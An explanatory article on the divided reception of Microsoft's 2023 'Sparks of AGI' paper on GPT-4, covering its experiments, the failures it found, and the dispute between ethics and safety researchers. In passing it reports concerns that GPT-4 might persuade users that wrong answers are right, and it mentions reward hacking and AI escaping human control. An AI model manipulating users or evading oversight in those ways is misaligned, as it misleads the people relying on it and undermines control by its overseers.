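# The divided reception of Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence

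## GPT-4, general intelligence and the two groups that reacted

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4" is a paper that fourteen Microsoft researchers posted online on 22 March 2023. It is about GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested over a billion dollars. The researchers reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in fields as different as mathematics, law and psychology. They concluded that one could see it as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can.

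Critics called the Sparks paper marketing and said its central claim was untestable, while people who expected AGI within a few years cited it as evidence. The paper also became part of an older dispute between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers.

### How GPT-4 works

GPT-4 is a large language model, which is a neural network (a huge mathematical function with adjustable numbers) trained on a great mass of text to predict the next word. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve similar predictions. To write an answer, the trained model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio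 programme in which several of the Microsoft researchers told their story, compares this to a phone that offers "late" after someone types "Sorry, I'm gonna be home". Programmers don't write rules for recipes or biology exams. The model learns whatever it can do with them from text, and we can't tell how much that is from the training procedure alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepts text and images and produces text. After training the model to predict text, OpenAI tuned it with human feedback. People judged sample answers, and further training steered the model towards the kind they preferred. The headline results were exam scores. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human candidates. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. The same table includes much weaker results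 on some programming tests. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode, and its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was in the bottom 5%. OpenAI also warned that the model invented facts, made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 may help explain why people could disagree so widely about what the model was. The company could forecast quite precisely how well GPT-4 would predict text and still be unsure what it would be able to do. Early in training, OpenAI forecast the model's final prediction error on a body of computer code by fitting a curve to much smaller models, some of which had used a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The curve was L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the error that would remain however much computing power was used. This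 forecast was accurate, but abilities were harder to predict. OpenAI predicted performance well on most of a set of coding problems, but on a reasoning task named Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 reversed a trend in which earlier models had done worse as they grew.

Outsiders knew less again. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and gave competition and safety as its reasons.

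### A goal without an agreed test

No agreed test existed for whether a machine was generally intelligent. WIRED's *What’s AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), published a month after the Sparks paper, lists several proposals. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, wondered when a computer could enter a stranger's home and brew a pot of coffee. Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed testing whether a program could work as an accountant, a construction worker or a marriage counsellor. Ben Goertzel, who runs an AGI company, suggested testing whether one could get through college as a student does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote only of systems "generally smarter than humans".

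GPT-4 fares very differently under these definitions. It only produces text, so it fails Wozniak's test, which requires hands. It might do passably at one or two of Nilsson's jobs, but it could not do the construction work. Altman's phrase sets no pass mark, and WIRED remarked that so vague a measure would make it hard to tell whether anyone had reached AGI. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere for AI, told the magazine that many of the questions around AGI were less technical than value-driven, and that she did not expect a single moment when researchers could declare it achieved. The Microsoft team used a definition based on reasoning, planning and learning from experience, which Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* quotes, but other researchers could use a different one.

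### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

AI ethics researchers prioritize the harm that AI systems do now, including biased decisions, exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) gives the example of a system that denies women the credit limit it would grant equally qualified men. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED jointly investigated another case, a Dutch algorithm that was more likely to recommend single mothers and Arabic speakers for welfare-fraud investigation.

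AI safety researchers, many of whom call their subject "alignment", prioritize the risk that very capable AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. As Piper described it, they feared that training and oversight methods would become less effective as systems grew more powerful, until people had handed the future to machines whose goals they did not understand and could not change.

The two fields also explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to a later technical agenda on problems such as "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. On that view, a bad outcome usually means that someone specified the goal wrongly, and researchers ask how to make the system pursue the objective.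 Ethics research grew out of critical theory and the social study of science. Its practitioners tend to see a bad outcome as an old inequality that a machine now repeats at scale, so they ask whose objective the system was given.

The two groups also worked in different places. The ethics group had two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, both dating from 2018. It also had the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the safety group had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its work came out as preprints and blog posts. Its members worked at the companies that built the most capable models (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic) and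 at several non-profits. One of these, the Future of Life Institute, had received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. Another, AI Impacts, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022 on how likely it was that human inability to control AI could end humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. Much of the safety group's money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members had come to see AI catastrophe as the most pressing problem.

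### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The ethics side's best-known work on language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, came out in 2021, two years before GPT-4. It argued that models trained on ever larger scrapes of the internet over-represent dominant viewpoints, absorb biases that can damage marginalised people, and leave their makers with a "documentation debt", since nobody has recorded what the data contain. The parrot of the title is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding their meaning. The paper recommended weighing environmental impact and financial cost first, spending money on choosing and documenting data, and looking for research directions other than bigger models. Gebru lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team after refusing a demand to take her name off the paper; according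 to TIME, she says that Google fired her and Google says that she resigned. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, became one of the most outspoken critics of the Sparks paper. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's training data probably looked bad to people who had asked for that kind of documentation.

### Why they distrusted each other

Little of the hostility was new in 2023. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper from January 2020, had already described a "near-term" camp that found long-term worries overblown and distracting, and a "long-term" camp in which some thought that long-term problems dwarfed the nearer ones.

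In an August 2022 article, Piper described the two groups as camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other", a line that also appears in the Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022).

By the end of 2022, critics were naming people and sums of money. In WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Gebru argued that billionaires close to effective altruism had bent AI research towards their own priorities, and that the result hurt marginalised people while promising them utopia. Her main example was OpenAI, whose founders had set out to build AGI that would benefit everyone. In her account, the company set off a race to build ever larger models with GPT-3. Some people who took AI risk seriously also saw the awkwardness of safety researchers' close ties to AI companies. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*,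 a blog post from that summer, imagines a world in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties, and points out that two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

Safety researchers also had grievances, which *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collected alongside those of the ethics side. Safety researchers felt that ethics researchers dismissed catastrophic risk with words like "fearmongering" rather than sound arguments. If the risk was real, they thought, working only on present harms was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Under a copy of Gebru's essay posted on an effective altruism forum, one commenter wrote of "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". Another thought that Gebru was wrong about the movement's motives but that its members should take up the harms she described.

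Bristow and colleagues identify one root of the dispute as a factual disagreement about how likely AI agents that nobody can control are. Safety researchers generally expected such agents to become possible eventually, while ethics researchers thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The claim that GPT-4 was already a partial AGI bore directly on this disagreement. It gave people who believed it reason to expect the danger sooner, while skeptics could see it as more hype that drew money and attention away from people already being hurt.

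The division was real but is easily overstated. Roytburg and Miller mapped 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors in the same field. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their data, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how far each dealt with the other field, and it labelled 95.4% "disengagement". This is evidence of separation more than of dislike, since a paper on errors in facial recognition has little reason to discuss runaway AI. The model labelled only 32 papers "radical confrontation". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) places the fighting elsewhere, on Twitter and in conferences, preprints and public wagers between opposing researchers.

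Neither group was united. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson divided safety researchers into an "Orthodox" branch, which tended to think that a few elite engineers would decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, and a "Reform" branch, which he estimated included a large fraction of those working in universities and companies. Bristow and colleagues describe the division into two camps as a stereotype, and list questions on which opinions don't follow it, such as whether intelligence can be measured. They add that both groups wanted stronger regulation and doubted that technology companies took their responsibilities seriously.

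### September 2022 to May 2023

The Microsoft team's work began in secret. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, visitors to Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington, demonstrated GPT-4 to a group that included Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. Soon afterward, This American Life reports, a limited number of employees got access under non-disclosure agreements and began testing the model on problems they had invented.

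OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on Tuesday 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported that day on its high test scores and remaining limitations. In its announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had spent six months working to make the model more factual and better at refusing improper requests. That work would have begun around mid-September, so the version that the Microsoft researchers first used had probably had little of it and was different from the one the public received.

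The Sparks paper followed on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. That month the Future of Life Institute also published an open letter, the pause letter, calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 31 March, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) named Musk among the signatories and noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. On 7 April Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, recorded *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in which they were equally impatient with the paper and the letter.

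The paper reached a much wider public on 16 May, when the New York Times ran a story about it. Two days later, Axios described experts as divided over whether programs like GPT-4 were on course for AGI. It said that many, like the Microsoft team, saw a clear path, while others expected the technology to level off and the search for AGI to move to other approaches.

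## What the Microsoft researchers tested and concluded

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4 was intelligent or only good at sounding intelligent. Their paper covers dozens of tasks in about 155 pages. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, ran the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research and was known mainly for mathematical work on optimization and algorithms. His co-authors included Peter Lee.

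### Why the team made up its own tests

Researchers usually test a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The model's score means little if the questions appeared in its training data, because it may have memorized the answers. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so the Microsoft team couldn't rule this out.

BIG-bench, a Google-led collection of around 200 tests, has a code hidden in its files so that people can tell whether a model has trained on them. In a 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck said that GPT-4 knew the code and concluded that it had seen all of BIG-bench. That goes a little further than the evidence, since the code only shows that some file containing it was in the training data, but GPT-4's knowledge of the code was reason enough to distrust its score on the tests.

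He also complained that most standard tests were too easy for GPT-4, and that exams written for people rest on unstated assumptions about the candidate. Interviewers hiring programmers, for example, don't check whether candidates will remember today's work tomorrow, because they can take that for granted with people, though not with GPT-4. Answer keys are also little help when a task has many good answers. If the key for a favourable film review is one that somebody wrote earlier, it is unclear whether a model should gain or lose marks for writing a different and perhaps better one.

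The team therefore invented tasks that they thought nobody would have put online, and followed them up in conversation. Bubeck thought the conversation mattered a great deal, because a search engine can also answer hard questions and nobody calls it intelligent. For him, GPT-4 was different because it could explain an answer and discuss it. According to *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists*, a critical essay about the paper, the team modelled this approach on experimental psychology. Since their non-disclosure agreements kept them from talking to anyone without access, a small group met every Friday in a conference room to compare results.

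Using new tasks made it less likely that GPT-4 had already seen the answers, but the researchers had to judge for themselves whether its responses were good. They also could not search OpenAI's training data, so they relied on their own knowledge of the internet to decide whether a task was new.

Some of the early tasks were not very new. Bubeck recalled trying mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, and wondering each time whether the answer was already online. Another early request was for a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof goes back to Euclid and appears in many textbooks, so the novelty was in making it rhyme without breaking the logic. Bubeck was still impressed. He told an MIT seminar in March that his reaction was "What is going on?", according to a New York Times story that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

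### Nine eggs and a laptop

The stacking puzzle was meant to test whether GPT-4 had a feel for physical objects. The researchers listed a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and asked how to stack them stably.

ChatGPT, the older model, suggested standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. Nobody could carry out the last step. Bubeck agreed with his interviewer on This American Life that ChatGPT was "just continuing the sentence".

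GPT-4's answer began with the book, flat on a table or the floor. The eggs went on the book in a 3-by-3 square, with some space between them, to distribute the weight. The laptop went on the eggs with its screen down and its keyboard up, followed by the bottle and finally the nail, on the bottle cap with its point upwards. The answer included a warning not to crack the eggs.

The order depends on facts that the prompt left out. Eggs are fragile, but nine of them spread out can hold up something flat. A nail can support very little, so it has to go on top. Nobody had given the model the objects' sizes and weights, or a rule that large objects go at the bottom. Bubeck called its response "absolutely the right answer", and the researchers began to wonder whether they were seeing a new kind of intelligence.

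That is generous, since loose eggs on a hard book cover would probably roll. The comparison with ChatGPT is better evidence than GPT-4's answer alone. Both models had the same prompt, and a careful person might at least try GPT-4's plan.

### A unicorn in code

Bubeck woke one night wondering whether GPT-4 could draw. The version he was using took in and produced only text, so he asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents. TikZ commands specify shapes, positions and colours, and another program turns them into a picture. GPT-4 therefore had to use numbers to place every part of the unicorn, without seeing the result. Bubeck chose a unicorn because his three-year-old daughter loved them, and because he was fairly sure that nobody had posted one written in TikZ online.

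The unicorn picture was crude, with an oval body, four rectangular legs with small square hooves, a mane, an oval head, and a small yellow triangle on top. Bubeck thought the crudeness was part of what made it remarkable, because the model had assembled the parts that make something a unicorn. He contrasted the model with older image-recognition networks, which could label a photograph of a cat correctly and then fail when the image was altered very slightly. Researchers took this as a sign that those networks had never had the concept of a cat.

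His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a pink unicorn from somewhere. The team then ran an experiment relevant to her suspicion, deleting the code for the horn and turning the animal to face the other way. They gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4, which had no record of the original drawing, and explained that it was a unicorn that needed a horn.

Turning the animal round changes where the horn should go. If the head had been three units to the right of the centre, it would now be three units to the left, and a horn copied from the old drawing would float somewhere above the tail. To place the horn correctly, the model had to identify the head from the code, then work out where the horn should sit on it and which way it should point. GPT-4 added a horn to the head.

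Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems", as Eisenstein quotes him in *A test of artificial intelligence*. On the podcast, Bubeck said that GPT-4 really understood what a unicorn was. The paper, as quoted in *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists*, claimed that the experiment showed GPT-4 could "see" although it was a pure language model.

The experiment counts against the simplest form of Kamar's suspicion, that the model was reproducing a complete drawing it had memorized, but it doesn't show how the model located the head. GPT-4 might have learned from other TikZ drawings how people usually lay out animals, and critics soon asked how rare such drawings were. Because explanations like this remain open, "undeniable" is too strong a word for the result.

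### The cat, the basket and the box

Lee's favourite experiment tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, even when the belief is false. Young children find this hard. In the story he gave GPT-4, John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a basket and a box. John puts the cat in the basket and leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to the box and leaves for work. Both then come back, and Lee asked GPT-4 what everyone thinks.

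The right answer requires tracking what each person believes as well as where the cat is, because the cat is now in the box but John never saw it move. GPT-4 answered that John would think the cat was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box, assuming the two had no reason to distrust each other. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing because they were not sentient.

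Lee said that this gave him joy, disturbed him and made him lose sleep. Bubeck was less troubled and made stronger claims. He told the podcast that GPT-4 had a "very sophisticated theory of mind" and that he couldn't distinguish its level from an adult's. As further evidence, he described an argument with his wife in which he hadn't understood what she wanted. He explained the situation to GPT-4 and found its advice detailed and thoughtful.

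This experiment fits the team's method less well than the others. This American Life calls the puzzle fairly famous, so GPT-4's training data probably included versions of it. The program also reports that the older model, ChatGPT, could not make sense of such questions, but Bubeck mentioned a recent paper that put ChatGPT at roughly the level of a seven-year-old. If that estimate was right, GPT-4 had improved on an ability that its predecessor already had in part.

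### Coding interviews, made-up tools and a letter from Gandhi

To support the claim of general intelligence, the team needed good results across many kinds of task as well as a few striking answers. Bubeck's strongest quantitative results were in programming. GPT-4 passed all its mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it scored better than every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned that a headline about Amazon hiring GPT-4 would be misleading, for the reason he had given about tests designed for people. Even so, he called the model "absolutely superhuman at coding". That is hard to accept without qualification, because GPT-4 had done badly on hard Leetcode problems and on Codeforces in OpenAI's own tests. It was probably very good at interview problems and much worse at competitive programming.

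Other tasks combined subjects that people rarely put together. The researchers asked for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron as a candidate for US president, mathematical proofs in the style of Shakespeare, and a Socratic dialogue on the dangers of language models. They also made practical requests, such as a program to judge a person's risk of diabetes from their age, sex, weight, height and blood test results. Mixing subjects made it less likely that the model could copy a whole answer, but the individual subjects were not new, and the quality of writing such as the Gandhi letter is largely a matter of taste.

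BigDATAwire (2023) highlighted GPT-4's use of tools. If the prompt explained that a search engine or a calculator was available, and how to call it, GPT-4 would write the call at a suitable point in its answer. Bubeck said GPT-4 could also solve a problem with a made-up API (a set of commands through which one program uses another) that he had described in ordinary English. But when the team supplied commands that worked backwards, such as one that counted letters from the wrong end of a word, GPT-4 called them as if they were the normal versions.

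### How predicting words might produce intelligence

Bubeck admitted that almost nobody outside OpenAI had expected intelligence to come out of next-word prediction. He explained it by comparison with image recognition. When researchers train a neural network to tell cats from cars, its early layers learn to detect edges without being told to, because images are made of shapes with edges and detecting them helps with the task. Bubeck suggested that something similar had happened to GPT-4 on a far larger scale. In his view, its training text was so varied that the only structure common to all of it was intelligence, so the model could predict the text well only by becoming intelligent.

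Bubeck supported this with an earlier Microsoft project named Lego, in which researchers trained two neural networks to solve school-level systems of linear equations. Network A trained on equations alone, and network B trained on the same equations and Wikipedia. B did much better, even though it had more to learn and most of it was irrelevant. After training on systems with three variables, A could solve systems of that size but failed with four or five variables, while B could solve those too. Bubeck thought the varied data had forced B to learn more general components, which it could then combine. He rejected the idea that B had simply learned from the Wikipedia article on linear equations.

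The Lego result makes Bubeck's account of GPT-4 more plausible because, in a controlled comparison, variety helped a network go beyond its training examples. But going from linear equations to intelligence in general is a very large step, and the team knew little about GPT-4's training data. Bubeck called his idea a "reasonable hypothesis" and expected it to take years, maybe decades, to find out whether it was correct.

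### How far Eldan, Lee and Kamar were convinced

Ronen Eldan, a mathematician on the team, began as a firm skeptic. He explained his view to This American Life with a story about his wife, a psychologist. In Tel Aviv the couple once met a mathematics professor who said he was studying isoperimetry on sections of the discrete hypercube. She replied that he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from her husband. It happened to be exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan was sure that language models were also repeating phrases without understanding them. A better model might seem to understand for longer, but enough questions would show that it didn't.

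He then spent days discussing advanced mathematics with GPT-4, trying to expose it, and felt he was "running out of ammo". He eventually gave up and accepted that it was an intellectual being, at least by his own standards. He compared the experience to an engineer first seeing a working steam engine. Moments later he took some of this back, saying that maybe he didn't want to call it intelligent, only capable of doing what an intelligent human could.

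Eldan's change of mind carries some weight, because he had predicted that he would catch a bluff and was working in a field where he could have caught one. But the conversation was private, so other people can check very little of it.

Lee had been skeptical too, and worried about the money Microsoft was putting into the technology. At the demonstration in September 2022, GPT-4 answered a biology exam question correctly and then explained the answer, repeatedly using the word "because". Lee had thought such a system could only find correlations and couldn't possibly grasp cause and effect. He told the New York Times that his skepticism turned into frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear". He still declined to say that GPT-4 truly understood anything, but the experience made him wonder whether a big part of human intelligence was simpler and less special than people think. His caution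 is somewhat at odds with the view that the Times attributed to Bubeck and his colleagues, that GPT-4 showed a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts.

Kamar was more interested in usefulness. In an April 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, she said that GPT-4 went beyond repeating patterns from the internet because it could combine information in ways that gave people new ideas to build on, though she did not claim that all of those ideas were correct. She thought the model had no purpose of its own and would need other components around it before it could reliably help anyone.

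### What GPT-4 got wrong

The researchers reported failures throughout the paper and gave a section to the model's weak planning. GPT-4 played tic-tac-toe very badly and couldn't solve a Sudoku. It also confidently stated that the Seattle airport had a McDonald's near gate C2, when the restaurant was in another part of the airport.

GPT-4 often failed at arithmetic problems such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, which comes to 41,170, when it answered immediately. When the researchers prompted it to write out all the intermediate steps first, its accuracy reached 100% for numbers between 1 and 40 and 90% for numbers between 1 and 200. They took this as a sign of poor planning, since GPT-4 generated its answer one word at a time and did much better with the partial results written out, whereas a person can hold the first product in mind while working out the second.

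Writing out the steps helps less when a problem requires trial and error. In Bubeck's favourite example, GPT-4 had to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 so that the total changed in a specified way. Changing the 3 to a 4, for example, raises the total by 7. A person would try a few digits mentally before answering, but GPT-4 named one more or less at random. The wrong answer then became part of the text from which it predicted the next words, and it made further mistakes to justify the first. Bubeck considered this a very serious limitation, particularly in mathematics.

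He called the invented facts hallucinations, the usual term for a model's confident falsehoods, and distinguished two cases. If GPT-4 added something false to a summary, a second copy of GPT-4 could find the error by comparing the summary with the original, and he expected researchers to solve that problem soon. In the airport case, there was no original to compare with. Nobody yet knew how to fix that problem, and he said it was an open question whether it could be fixed in this kind of model.

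GPT-4 also remembered nothing from one session to the next and couldn't easily learn a new concept. It had not proved any theorem that people couldn't already prove. According to The Decoder, the team conceded that the model did not show human-like "patterns of intelligence". In the abstract, they wrote that further progress might require something other than next-word prediction.

Maarten Sap, a Carnegie Mellon professor and critic of the paper, told the New York Times that the researchers acknowledged in its introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Outsiders had no access to the early version of GPT-4 used in the paper, which Microsoft said was more powerful than the public version.

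### Misinformation, bias, jobs and access

A section near the end of the paper discussed effects on society, including misinformation, biased output and the consequences for jobs. The researchers also warned of an "AI divide", in which some people would have powerful AI and many others would not. Most of these concerns were familiar from the ethics side of the older dispute, and the section added little to them.

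In her interview, Kamar said she was worried about what she called manipulation. GPT-4 was poor at recognizing the limits of its knowledge, didn't indicate when it lacked an answer, and might try to persuade the user that a wrong answer was right. As partial remedies, Microsoft's products gave GPT-4 the top search results before it answered, told it to cite a source for each fact so that the user could check it, and filtered offensive content. Kamar also wanted people to focus their testing on the worst cases, since a search engine that gives bad guidance on a critical health question does more harm than one that gets a trivial fact wrong.

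Bubeck had a worry closer to those of safety researchers. He thought a future system would need to run its own experiments, as babies do when they play with a ball, to discover anything new. But an experiment might mean running code or going on the internet, and he said it was "not hard to imagine what could go wrong there".

### Three claims in one abstract

The abstract, which BigDATAwire quotes, makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. The unicorn and the stacking puzzle are evidence for this claim, and a reader can accept them as examples of what the model could do without holding any theory of intelligence.

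The abstract also claims that GPT-4's abilities are broad, with performance "strikingly close to human-level" in all these tasks. Supporting that claim requires a comparison with people and a fair choice of tasks. The coding interviews allowed a comparison because the practice website had human users. There was no comparison for the unicorn drawing, and it is hard to say what a typical person would produce in TikZ. The researchers also chose most of the tasks themselves, and GPT-4 would have seemed further from human-level if they had included more games of tic-tac-toe and fewer essays.

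The authors wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. A reader can believe every result in the paper and still reject this conclusion, because it depends on how one defines AGI and how much an incomplete version may lack. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, asked in Communications of the ACM whether a calculator would qualify.

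When an interviewer distinguished a "lowercase" general intelligence from the uppercase AGI that the field aims for, Bubeck agreed that GPT-4 was the lowercase kind. He thought it could discuss and reason about almost any topic but lacked memory and the ability to learn, and that it would qualify as AGI if it had them. He did not think it needed a body. He also did not think it had to cope with every possible environment or always choose the best action, because people can't do either.

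### "First Contact"

Bubeck presented the work that spring in a series of talks titled "First Contact", meaning contact with another intelligence. He spoke at MIT in March, at Harvard on 31 March, according to the Kempner Institute's *First Contact* (2023), and at Stanford on 5 April. In its announcement, *First Contact*, MIT CSAIL promised a discussion of "whether artificial INTELLIGENCE has arrived" (capitals in the original). A few weeks after the MIT talk, he spoke at the University of Washington, which, at his request, did not record the event.

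*The Memo* (2023), a newsletter about AI, claimed on 24 March that the paper was originally titled "First Contact With an AGI System" and that Microsoft had changed the title. The original title would have stated as fact what the published abstract says one could reasonably believe. Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had struggled to find words for what the model was doing, and that they chose "Sparks of AGI" expecting the phrase to excite their fellow researchers. Bubeck later left Microsoft and, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*, joined OpenAI's technical staff.

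## The case that the paper was untestable marketing

Gary Marcus responded to the Sparks paper within days in an essay, *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?*, which Communications of the ACM republished. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". In early April, Emily Bender called it a "fan fiction novella" on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In May, Maarten Sap told the New York Times that big companies were co-opting the research paper format for "PR pitches".

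The critics made four charges, often together: the label was too loose to refute, outsiders couldn't check the experiments, the paper looked like science but hadn't passed peer review, and Microsoft stood to profit if people believed it. This section treats the charges separately because the evidence for them differs. A claim can be testable or untestable whether or not the person making it has something to sell.

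### How loose the label was

Marcus asked why a calculator, Siri, or Eliza (a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' statements back into questions) wouldn't also count as an early and incomplete AGI if GPT-4 did. A calculator was better at arithmetic than GPT-4, and one could describe everything it couldn't do as the incomplete part.

Taken literally, the comparison is unfair. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" based its argument on breadth, and a calculator does only one kind of thing. Siri covered more subjects, but it couldn't repair a drawing and then discuss a proof. The label therefore excludes both, but Marcus's question is much harder to answer for the machines between them and GPT-4. The paper sets no minimum for how many abilities an early AGI must have, or how good it must be at them, so we can't say how far GPT-4 exceeded the standard or whether GPT-3 had already met it.

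Claims about general intelligence can be more precise than this. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". People could tell he was wrong about "soon" because they knew which abilities to look for.

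Levine points out in *Cargo Cult AI* that nobody has a comprehensive theory of what intelligence is or how it arises. An astronomer can use Newton's theory to calculate where Mars should be on a given night and then look. The Microsoft team had no theory that predicted what an early AGI would get right or wrong, so neither a good plan for stacking eggs nor a lost game of tic-tac-toe could settle whether GPT-4 was one. Levine proposes that a true AGI would ask why things happen and devise experiments to test its explanations, and says that language models like GPT-4 fail this criterion. Committing to such a criterion makes a claim to AGI testable, although other researchers can still reject the criterion. Andrea Martin, who leads a Max Planck research group on language and computation, dismissed the concept itself, calling AGI a "red herring" in The Register (2023).

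Microsoft's researchers also stated their claim at several strengths. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* says in its abstract that GPT-4 "could reasonably" be viewed as an early version of an AGI. Marcus quotes a flatter sentence from the same paper, "GPT-4 attains a form of general intelligence". On Twitter, Bubeck announced that it was "time to face it, the sparks of #AGI have been ignited". Defenders can answer criticism of the tweet by pointing to the abstract, but far more people see a tweet or a headline than a 155-page paper. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate*, a summary of the New York Times story, opens without the abstract's qualifications, reporting that Microsoft says its AI can reason the way humans do.

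### What outsiders could not check

Marcus cared more about secrecy than about the label. OpenAI and Microsoft had published two giant papers about GPT-4, he wrote, without revealing its architecture or training data. He compared them to a crank who wants scientific credit for an idea but refuses to explain how it works and offers only to show its results. Marcus exaggerated a little when he wrote that "absolutely nothing" was known about the model, since OpenAI had said it was trained to predict text and then tuned with human feedback. But many models were trained this way, so that description didn't explain why GPT-4 did better.

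The secrecy about GPT-4's training data did more damage to the paper's case than the secrecy about its architecture. Readers could see whether GPT-4 put the horn on the unicorn's head without knowing the architecture, though knowing it would help to explain how the model did so. But the paper's argument depended on the tasks being new, and only a search of the training data could establish that. Marcus noted that people had already reported contamination, meaning test questions that had ended up in the training text. The Microsoft team couldn't search the data either.

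OpenAI also never released the version that the team had tested, so nobody outside the two companies could repeat the experiments under the same conditions. The New York Times concluded that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims.

Outsiders could still make partial checks. The public version of GPT-4 was already out when the paper appeared, and anyone with access could type in the egg puzzle or the sums. The public had also been able to use a relative of the early model. On 14 March, as GeekWire reported, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing search chatbot had been running on GPT-4. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that people who had used it had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model".

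Microsoft maintained that the version tested in the paper was more powerful than the public one, so these checks could support the paper but not contradict it. If the public GPT-4 stacked the eggs sensibly, that supported the paper, since a stronger model should do at least as well. But if it put them on top of the nail, Microsoft could reply that the stronger version had done better, however many such failures a critic collected.

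Such checks also lost value over time. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had told Marcus that OpenAI was adding its users' experiments to its training data. If a researcher invented a puzzle that GPT-4 failed, OpenAI could train a new version on that conversation. If the new version then solved the puzzle, the researcher couldn't tell whether it reasoned better or had just seen the puzzle before. Marcus thought this destroyed the scientific community's ability to test whether these models could handle new cases, which he considered the single most critical question. That seems too strong, because a researcher can always write another puzzle. But each puzzle is a reliable test only once, and the Microsoft team's puzzles were no longer reliable because it had published them.

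Marcus didn't object to trade secrets in general. He wrote that he didn't expect Coca-Cola to publish its formula, but he wouldn't give the company scientific credit for an advance that nobody else could examine. This distinction seems sensible, because although OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the data, those reasons don't make the results more credible. Marcus also argued that GPT-4's risks gave the public a right to more openness than it has with soft drinks.

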